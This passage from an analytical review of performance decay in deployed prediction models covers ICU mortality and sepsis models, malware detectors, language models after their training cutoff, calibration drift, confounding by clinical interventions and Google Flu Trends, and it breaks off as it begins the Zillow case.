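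### Health records: sudden drops and long stable periods

Health records allow longer and more varied back-tests. Nestor and colleagues used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die during the stay. They retrained every model each year on all earlier records. They also tried presenting the same measurements in two ways, under the database's 181 codes or in 68 groups defined by clinical experts. One group, for example, combined the two heart rate codes.

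| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that allows for missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

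The drops are measured from the first test year to the worst later year. Models that used raw codes deteriorated rapidly when the record system changed in 2008. Yearly retraining did not prevent this, because the first models tested on the new codes had no examples of them in their training data. Most models did not recover quickly, though GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. The hospital had changed how it recorded patients, and the patients themselves had not suddenly changed, so people who knew what the codes meant could remove most of the loss in performance.

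A random split would have hidden nearly all of this decline. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on a random split and averaged 0.76 in the back-test. Even that average understates the problem, because it combines good years with the year after the switch.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on record-keeping in American cancer registries. Models that predict five-year survival from lung cancer improved sharply in 1988, when the registries introduced more detailed codes for how far a tumour had spread. Many of those models lost accuracy just as sharply in 2003, when the registries dropped the codes. Models trained partly on data from before 1988 avoided this loss, possibly because they had learned to predict survival without the codes. For all three cancers in the study, a neural network was the best model or tied for best on a random split of the data, but logistic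 regression overtook it once the models were about four years old for lung cancer, five for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer.

Other records in the same study gave little sign of decay. The AUROC stayed fairly stable for deaths on the liver transplant waiting list from 2005 to 2017, for findings in chest X-rays from 2010 to 2018, and for deaths in intensive care from 2009 to 2020. The intensive care data come from the same Boston hospital, after its change of system. (For the hospital's data, Zhou and colleagues knew each date only to within three years, which would smooth out a brief drop.)

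A stable AUROC does not rule out every kind of decay, since it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overstated the risk of kidney injury. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, which probably contributed to the overstatement. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would overstate the risk by about a quarter.

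Davis and colleagues found changes both in the rate of the injury and in how strongly the patients' characteristics predicted it. This was therefore not pure label shift, which the simple correction of the probabilities described in the theory section would repair. As the strength of the predictors changed, overprediction kept growing for the regressions but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports stable ranking and worsening calibration for deaths within 30 days of admission too.

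Calibration can drift much further than this. EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% for British and Irish patients in 2001, when 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, almost three times the actual death rate of 2.8%. The predictions rose because patients had higher-risk characteristics, but the formula did not account for surgery becoming safer.

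Drift in calibration need not change any decision, however. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) back-tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals on data up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between years, even during the pandemic, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. Net benefit also did not differ significantly between years at the alarm thresholds that mattered. This measure counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed case. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that develops such models. Only about 2% of patients had delirium or sepsis, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that clinical models do not always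 become useless quickly.

### How often a one-year-old model falls behind

These studies can't be used to estimate how often decay happens, because the researchers picked a few tasks that interested them. Ji and colleagues came closer by predicting whether each of the 242 most frequent diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results in an insurer's records, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, would occur in the next three months. For every year from 2015 to 2020 (from 2017 for diagnoses), they compared a logistic regression trained on the previous year with one trained on the current year. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

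By this standard, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020, the pandemic year. At most 242 tasks were from 2020, so at least a quarter of that year's tasks had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% in the earlier years. In an ordinary year, then, a one-year-old model nearly always ranked patients about as well as a new one. The results don't cover five-year-old models, and the study's measure cannot detect the calibration drift that Davis and colleagues found.

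Many of the shifts had mundane causes. Laboratories changed the formula they use to estimate kidney function, and the result then appeared in the records under a new name. When Ji and colleagues merged the old and new names, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well. In 2019 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, changed what it would pay for, which made consultations in hospital much less common. Among patients with heart failure, the share who had one within three months fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. This is an example of concept shift that could not have been detected from information about the patients.

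Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of tasks had shifted for at least some group of patients. This figure deserves much less weight, because they found the groups by searching for cases on which the newer model had done better, and the search could use the outcome as well as the patient's characteristics. If two models were trained on separate samples from one unchanging population, the second might happen to give slightly higher risks to people over 60. It would then look better, even in fresh data, in a group made up of the over-60s who fell ill and the younger people who stayed well. Without knowing how often the search finds a group when nothing has shifted, one cannot tell how many of the reported shifts are real.

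### Malware: shift with an opponent

People who write malicious software try to evade detectors, whereas hospitals don't change their codes to defeat a model, so decay should be faster in malware detection. The best-known back-test is consistent with this. For *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, trained published detectors on the first year and tested them month by month on the next two. One detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was about 0.9 on a random split but averaged about 0.6 over the two later years.

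*TESSERACT* also describes two errors that had made earlier results look better. First, besides training on apps newer than their test apps, some researchers had taken their harmless and malicious apps from different years, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the year. Second, some test sets contained too much malware. As with the medical test at two prevalences, more of a detector's alarms are right when malware is common, so these test sets made detectors look better than they were. Someone who trains and tests a detector on an even mixture may then blame new malware for a drop in deployment that is partly label shift. *TESSERACT* held the share of malware at a realistic level, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is mainly due to time.

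### Which models decay fastest, and how much is harder data

Two papers from 2026 examine such drops in accuracy more closely. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) divides the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the later period, and averages this ratio over the following years. On the school yearbook portraits from Wild-Time, one model trained around 1970 scored 99% on portraits of its own time and 77% on later ones, which was about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later periods. Those newer models must therefore have scored roughly 86%, so about 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and about 9 from the model's age.

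This division is less reliable than it looks. In Wild-Time's own comparison, a network trained on all years classified 94.6% of the later portraits correctly, which suggests that they are not so hard for a model with enough examples. If the fresh models had too few portraits from their own period to learn from, the ratio wrongly attributes their errors to the difficulty of the portraits. The ratio also makes old models look better than they are on a question with two possible answers, since random guessing would be right half the time and so keep 58% of an accuracy of 86%.

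The choice of split date matters at least as much. Across all training years, the same model averaged 95.0% on its own period and 92.8% on later ones, a loss of only 2.2 points. Wild-Time splits the portraits at 1970, close to the worst date for the model, when hair and clothes were changing fast.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared several kinds of model on the same portraits, on Amazon reviews and on research preprints. On the portraits, a large convolutional network (which builds its answer from small local patterns) scored 92.8% on its training period and 79.0% on later years. The simplest network, which has no built-in information about which parts of a picture are next to each other, fell from 69.3% to about 62%. On the reviews, too, the models that best fitted their training period lost the most. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the strongest clues within a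 period, such as details around the eyes, go out of date first. They warn that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust in use.

The simple network lost fewer points, but it was still 17 points less accurate than the convolutional network on the later portraits, so this result is not a reason for a developer to choose it. Which network declined faster also depends on the scale. Guessing gets half the portraits right, so the convolutional network began 43 points above chance and lost 32% of that lead, while the simple one began 19 points above chance and lost 37%. The ranking changed at the longest intervals, where all the models were close to chance. It can change sooner on other data. On satellite images, the model of Iovine and colleagues that was most accurate on images from its training period fell from 32.8% to 21.3% on later ones, while another fell from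 30.8% to 26.8%.

Holzinger and Colletti found no such trade-off on the research preprints. Nearly all models began with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.98 and lost about 0.03. But every text model in the study used the output of a language model that other researchers had released in 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2010" therefore relied on a model trained on nine more years of text, including words that nobody used in 2010. Such a back-test underestimates decay, at least for test years before 2019.

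### Language models after their training cutoff

The same problem is unavoidable with large language models, which learn from text up to a cutoff date and which few people can afford to retrain for a back-test. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) did retrain some for *Mind the Gap*, though the models were tiny by today's standards. They trained one model on news and scientific abstracts up to 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included the test years, then tested both on text from 2018 and 2019. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity was 6% to 16% higher for the model trained only on text up to 2017, depending on the kind of text. The gap grew with time, and making the model larger did not close it.

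An average over all words understates how much a language model's decline on newer text matters for some uses. Most words in a news story are as predictable as they were ten years ago. The model gets worse at predicting names, figures and new terms, which are often what the reader wants to know.

For later models, researchers mostly compare scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff. A lower score on the newer questions has three possible explanations, each of which leaves different evidence. The model may lack facts it needs (stale knowledge), its training text may have included the older questions and their answers (leakage), or the newer questions may be harder.

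| Explanation | Does the fall come at each model's own cutoff? | Do people also do worse on the newer questions? | Does it help to supply recent facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale knowledge | Yes, often gradually | No | Yes |
| Leakage | Yes | No | Little |
| Harder questions | No, at the same date for all models | Yes | Little |

Leakage differs from the other two in that nothing has got worse. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind, but a quarter of the old test problems were in its training text, so it gets all of those right. It scores 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70% on the old test and 60% on new problems. The ten-point gap exists because the old test overstated the model's ability, not because the model decayed. A user with new problems would have got 60% on the first day.

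Programming and mathematics contests suit this comparison because their problems have exact dates and seldom depend on recent events. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) sorted contest problems by month of publication. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did much worse on problems published after August 2023, shortly before its release. The drop was largely confined to problems from the website LeetCode, and other models showed no similar drop at that date. Harder problems would have lowered every model's scores, so the best explanation is that earlier problems had leaked into the DeepSeek model's training data.

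*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on new mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. It also compared their results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school contest, using contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models did better on the 2024 problems than the contestants' scores would suggest, which is a strong sign that those problems had leaked into the training data. The leading models still did well on other new competitions, so their ability was real, although leakage had inflated their scores on the 2024 problems.

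Questions about the news also test whether a model's knowledge is out of date. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions from each day's newspapers and put them to models that could not look anything up. Between 2020 and 2024, accuracy fell by about a fifth on true-or-false questions and about a tenth on multiple-choice ones. The decline was gradual and began before the models' training cutoffs. This would be expected if people keep writing about an event for years, because a model's training text would then contain relatively little about the last few months it covers. Giving the models news articles from before the day of the question could improve accuracy, but the downward trend remained.

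Search thus restores part of the accuracy that a model loses as its training data ages. It works best when the error comes from a single missing fact, such as the current holder of an office or the new name of a function in a software library. The model still has to detect that its own answer may be out of date, find the right page and use it instead of what it learned in training. Search also makes leakage harder to exclude, because a model that can look up last week's news can often look up last week's contest solutions too. A fair test has to block pages published after the question or use questions that nobody has answered yet.

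## Studies of models in use

A back-test runs a model on stored records, which are tidier than the data a running system receives. On a hospital ward, laboratory results arrive late, managers decide which patients the model scores, and doctors act on its alarms. Only a live study captures these effects, because it evaluates the scores a model computed in use, from the data it had at the time. Researchers need not plan a live study in advance, because many systems save their scores, and they can compare these with patients' outcomes later.

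### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

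Epic gave its sepsis model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a University of Michigan team measured 0.63, using live scores from almost 40,000 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the study.

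Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so the loss of 13 to 20 points is not necessarily a sign of severe dataset shift. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and left out scores that came too late to help. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

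Part of the gap is therefore the difference between Epic's sites and Michigan under Epic's definition, which reflects the change of hospital and year. The rest is the difference between the two definitions at Michigan, which has nothing to do with shift. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how large this second part can be. They took the model's scores from 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020 and changed only which scores they counted.

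| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores from before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, yet the AUROC ranges over 40 points, at least twice the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. This happens because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the patient meets the formal criteria a median of 55 minutes after the order. The high score then counts as a successful prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, some sign of treatment came before the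 patient met the criteria.

The stricter rows may also understate the model's performance slightly. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it reached in the period counted. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances of a high score. If the scores were independent random numbers, one an hour, a patient with 5 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 86 only 5 times in 91, and the AUROC would be about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is much smaller, but it still lowers the AUROC and may help explain how a model could appear slightly worse than chance.

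Definition and timing could thus account for the whole gap, and shift may have contributed little. The model still gave little help to a hospital that bought it to find sepsis early, because Epic's test had credited it with cases that doctors had already recognized.

Shift is easier to see when researchers compare hospitals using the same method. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with almost none of the variation between sites due to chance. The same review pooled five studies of Epic's model for unplanned readmission and found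 an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. That gap may be so small because readmission is much easier to determine than the onset of sepsis, although three of the five studies had a serious risk of bias.

### A second version, tested live at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It fixes some of the earlier faults, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in live use across 227,091 encounters at four sites, from the day each site launched it. All four had made the local adjustment.

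| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of study | 4 months | 17 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model flags 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

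This time the developer's figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range that independent researchers found. The original version, which ran silently on the same patients, reached only 0.65 to 0.84 and performed worse than the new one at every site. A live test can therefore confirm a developer's claims. Because the measurements began at launch and Wong and colleagues did not report them as a trend, they show how well the model transferred to real use but not how well it will perform over time.

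The table also shows why a single national figure would mislead a hospital. A threshold of 14 at Michigan flags as large a share of sepsis patients as a threshold of 37 does at Emory, so either hospital would get far too many or far too few alarms if it used the other's threshold. The higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth may reflect an easier mix of patients rather than better predictions for any particular patient. Half of the encounters at those two sites lasted about five hours or less, and patients with minor complaints who soon go home are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that sepsis that begins outside the hospital, as most cases did at those sites, is probably easier to predict.

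The results overstate the model's performance because the study excluded some patients with sepsis. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour if a blood count is missing, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that flags 60% of the remaining sepsis patients flags only about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

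### When COVID-19 arrived

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared live alerts before and during the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, citing earlier reports, write that one sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled and that the hospital had to shut the model down.

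More alarms may reflect more sepsis rather than a less accurate model. The formula for the alarm rate from the theory section helps to check this. In the Michigan figures from before the pandemic, Epic's first model flagged about a third of patients with sepsis and about 17% of the rest. Under pure label shift those two rates stay fixed, so the overall alarm rate could not exceed a third even if every patient had sepsis. Doubling a rate of nearly one in five would exceed that limit. The limit would differ at a hospital with other rates, but such a large jump suggests that the model was responding to a new kind of patient. COVID-19 causes fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen, which also occur in sepsis. Whether an alarm for such a patient is false again depends on the definition of sepsis, because a virus can cause sepsis too.

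Other hospitals had no such surge. In the German back-tests by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, the sepsis model's alert rate at one hospital was 12.8% in 2019, 12.5% in 2020 and 12.8% in 2021. At the other, it rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share of patients with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. The rise began before the pandemic, which a comparison of only 2019 and 2021 would not have shown. A likelier cause than the pandemic is that the hospital was recording more observations about each patient, which gave the model more data that could trigger an alert.

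### Passing time or a different data pipeline

A model may perform worse in deployment than in testing because the world has changed since the test, or because the live system supplies different data from the database developers used to build the model. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötleş, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated these two causes for a model that predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch an infection there. The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on stored data from 2019–20 and 0.767 when it ran live on 26,864 encounters in 2020–21.

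To split this gap, they also computed the model's performance for 2020–21 from stored data. If A is the result from stored data for the earlier year, B the result from stored data for the later year, and C the live result for the later year, then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The first difference is due to the passage of time. The second measures the effect of the pipeline that delivers the data, because B and C concern the same year. The pipeline caused most of the gap. A research database is filled in after the event, so it can contain a result that nobody had yet entered when the live model needed it. A back-test on such a database captures the effect of time but misses the effect of the pipeline, which is present from the first day.

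Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also report a small gap, with their models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury averaging an AUROC of 94.8% on stored data and 94.2% in live use. But they measured both at the patient's discharge, when the record is nearly complete and the prediction is least useful, as Kamran and colleagues' results for Epic's model show.

### Longer records of unchanged models

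Few studies of models in live use follow a model long enough to see whether its performance decays. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, used stored scores from live use to track two models at Vanderbilt University's medical center. The first predicts readmission within 30 days. It came from hospitals in Ontario, and its probabilities were adjusted to Vanderbilt's patients. It performed well from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years and may have fallen slightly in the final year. Such a fall could mean that the model had begun to overestimate risk or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. The ratio is also a crude measure, because errors for high-risk and low-risk patients can cancel out.

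The second model estimates the risk that a patient will consider or attempt suicide within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one such case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the medical center had started to apply the model to a much broader population. Neither the model nor its original patient population had changed, and the number for that population was still 22. If these medians are comparable, at most about one in six flagged patients could have come from the original group after the change. A monthly chart for the whole hospital would have shown a sevenfold deterioration, and retraining on newer data from the original patients would not have corrected it.

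Among the long-term studies, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports the worst results. It covers four live systems in one large healthcare organization over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The calibration slope in the table shows whether the spread of predicted risks matches the spread of actual risks. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of ten have actual odds that differ by a factor of about five.

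| System | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

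All four systems declined, though the outpatient system's loss of two points is within the margin of error. Kopanitsa attributes the decline more to changes in how the organization worked than to changes in the patients. Over time, calibration worsened as more of the models' inputs were missing or late, but it had almost no relation to changes in patient demographics. In the first two systems, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed.

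This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Ötleş and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Two quantities that both drift steadily for two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and Kopanitsa presents the results as associations. The study also compares each model with its own past performance. It has no newly trained model for comparison, which could show whether the later patients were harder to predict. Because the four systems share one organization, a single overhaul of its record-keeping could have affected them all.

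### Why ranking can hold while calibration fails

In Kopanitsa's first two systems, the AUROC barely moved over six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. The back-tests on kidney injury had shown the same order of events. Some changes in medicine raise or lower nearly every patient's risk together. If a new treatment cuts every patient's odds of dying by 40%, a risk of 50% falls to 37.5% and a risk of 20% falls to 13%. An old model still ranks the two patients correctly but overstates both their risks. A change damages the ranking only if it affects patients unequally, as when an input goes missing for some of them.

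A model that has come to overestimate risk causes practical problems when a hospital acts on a threshold. If the hospital sends a specialist to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it will now send one to patients whose real risk is 20%. A hospital that visits its ten highest-ranked patients each day would notice no difference, as long as the model still ranks patients in the same order.

Part of the contrast in Kopanitsa's figures is a matter of scale, however. When a model ranks patients less well but spreads its scores as widely as before, its predictions become too extreme, so the slope must fall as well. If the scores of the ill and the well follow normal distributions with equal and unchanged spread, the slope falls in the proportion

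Φ⁻¹(new AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(old AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. For the ward system, the fall from 0.82 to 0.78 would by itself take the slope from 1.01 to about 0.85. The measured slope was 0.71, so roughly half of its dramatic fall follows from a modest loss of ranking ability. In the scan system the order was reversed. Its AUROC dropped by seven points, which would imply a slope of about 0.77, but the slope only fell to 0.89. Calibration often goes first, and a hospital that watches only the AUROC will often learn of trouble late, but it is not a law.

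### When a correct alarm counts against the model

A deployed model is supposed to change what people do, which interferes with measuring its performance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call this problem "confounding medical interventions" in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When clinicians respond to an alarm by preventing the event it predicted, the record shows an alarm with no event.

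In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 80 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 53% | 27% |
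| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as it was, but it scores worse on both measures, and more effective treatment would make its scores worse still. If doctors saved every flagged patient, none of the alarms would appear correct. An evaluator who saw only the second column might switch off a system that had spared 40 people. The recorded decline can also grow over the first months of use as staff learn to trust the alarms, which makes it look just like performance decay.

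Alarms can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used for Epic's second version requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alarm that leads a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the definition, and the alarm then counts as correct. They considered this possibility and found that the rate of sepsis at each site had stayed close to its historical level. Staff had also already been receiving alarms from the older version, so the switch changed less than a first launch would have. Both facts make the bias less likely but don't rule it out, because alarms could change which patients are labeled as having sepsis without changing how many are.

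Running a model silently, so that nobody sees its scores, avoids both effects. Wong and colleagues could do this for the old version but not for the new one, because the hospitals needed one of the two for patient care. A silent trial is easier to arrange before launch, but it cannot show how staff will react to the scores, so it tests the model's predictions without measuring whether patients benefit.

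### What remains unmeasured

Outcomes take time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay ranged from a day to eight weeks. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome in the meantime, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Some labels never arrive. Davis and colleagues could not count patients readmitted to a different hospital, and if more patients start to go elsewhere, the model will seem to overestimate the risk.

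Most models in use have no published live evaluation. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were running its second sepsis model by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still had the first. Wong and colleagues describe their study of four health systems, three years after the second version's release, as the first large validation of that version across several sites. Research on new models has similar gaps. Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, examined 80 studies of models meant to help against antibiotic resistance. Only 45% had tested their model on outside data and 23% had assessed calibration, although the selection favoured studies with outside tests. About one study in eleven wrongly described a random split of a single dataset as an outside test.

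Publication bias could make decay look either too common or too rare. The failure of a famous product makes a better paper than two uneventful years. On the other hand, companies have reason to publish their successes, and a hospital that quietly turns off a bad model gains little by announcing it. Long studies also include only models that stayed in use unchanged. Kopanitsa excluded every system that was retrained or given a new threshold during the study, and those may have been the ones that failed first or the ones that were best maintained.

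Even less has been published about deployed models outside medicine. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. A company that recommends films or products gets its labels within seconds, but it may retrain so often that no model stays in use long enough to show decay. Both have commercial reasons not to publish their figures, so the lack of reported decay isn't evidence that their models are stable. Hospital results also don't transfer easily to other fields. Decay rates from hospitals are a poor guide to fraud detection, for example, because fraudsters, like malware authors, try to evade detection.

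### How often and how badly

Studies of live models give a fairly definite range for the severity of decay. In the two comparisons that measured it directly, moving from stored data to live use lowered AUROC by about one point or less. Over the following 18 to 24 months, Kopanitsa's unchanged systems lost between two and seven points. A seven-point loss matters, but none of these models collapsed. Calibration worsened more, and the worst practical failures were sudden. They were caused by a new disease in the wards and by a decision to use a model on people it was not designed for. Knowing the usual yearly decline would not have helped in either case.

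The studies by Kopanitsa and by Davis and colleagues followed six live systems in total, and four declined on the patients they were meant for. Even if the six had been a random, independent sample of all hospital models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that decline would run from 22% to 96%. They were not chosen at random, and they were not independent, because all four declining systems belonged to one organization. A hospital about to install a model can conclude that a noticeable decline within two years is common enough to plan for, but it cannot work out the odds for its own model from these studies.

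## Case reports and surveys of practitioners

Outside medicine, the public evidence on deployed models consists largely of accounts of famous failures and of what engineers tell researchers. These sources can show how models fail, how their owners monitor them and what nobody measures, but not how often models fail, because failures are more likely to make the news than successes.

### Google Flu Trends

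Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically publishes this figure two weeks late.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 past values of the CDC's figure. If those values had been independent of one another, the best of 50 million random terms would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. But the values came from a few winters, so anything that peaks in winter matches them well. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, and terms with a less obvious link to the season may have remained. In 2009 a new strain of influenza spread outside the usual season, and the model missed it completely.

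Google updated the model that year, and its later errors were mostly overestimates. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in the next season, more than double the CDC's figure. From August 2011 to September 2013 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The average error was 0.49 percentage points of all doctor visits, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's older figures and the time of year. When Lazer and colleagues combined the two and corrected for Google's most recent errors, the error fell to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information about influenza. However, the model may never have been much more accurate than a simple projection. Lazer and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison by Goel and colleagues in which it did only slightly better.

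The most common explanation for the overestimates was that alarming news had led healthy people to search for information about flu. That could explain the errors in the winter of 2012–13, but not two years of them. Lazer and colleagues add that the same version of the model had performed adequately during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu of 2009. The bird flu result is weak evidence, because Google made that version in 2009 and could only have applied it to the earlier scare in retrospect.

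Lazer and colleagues consider changes to the search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, which could lead someone with a general question about flu to search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which may have prompted more searches about how to tell flu from a cold. Both kinds of search closely tracked the model's errors. If they are right, this is a case of concept shift, because the flu model stayed the same while Google's changes to search meant that the same volume of searches came from fewer ill people.

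The evidence for this is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so outsiders could not check whether those terms had become more common. It also reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012, so almost any error will come soon after some change. Overfitting, the third explanation, accounts for the failure of 2009 better than for the later overestimates, because terms that matched the flu by accident would be unlikely to produce errors in the same direction for two years. Google changed the model again in October 2013, but the same researchers' follow-up on the 2013–14 season, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, was no more favourable.

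Missing labels usually make decay hard to notice, but here the CDC published the correct figure every week, so outsiders could measure the error too. One week's error also helped to predict the next. If a retailer's private sales forecast had run 50% too high for a season, probably nobody outside the company would have known.

### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a home would sell for months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

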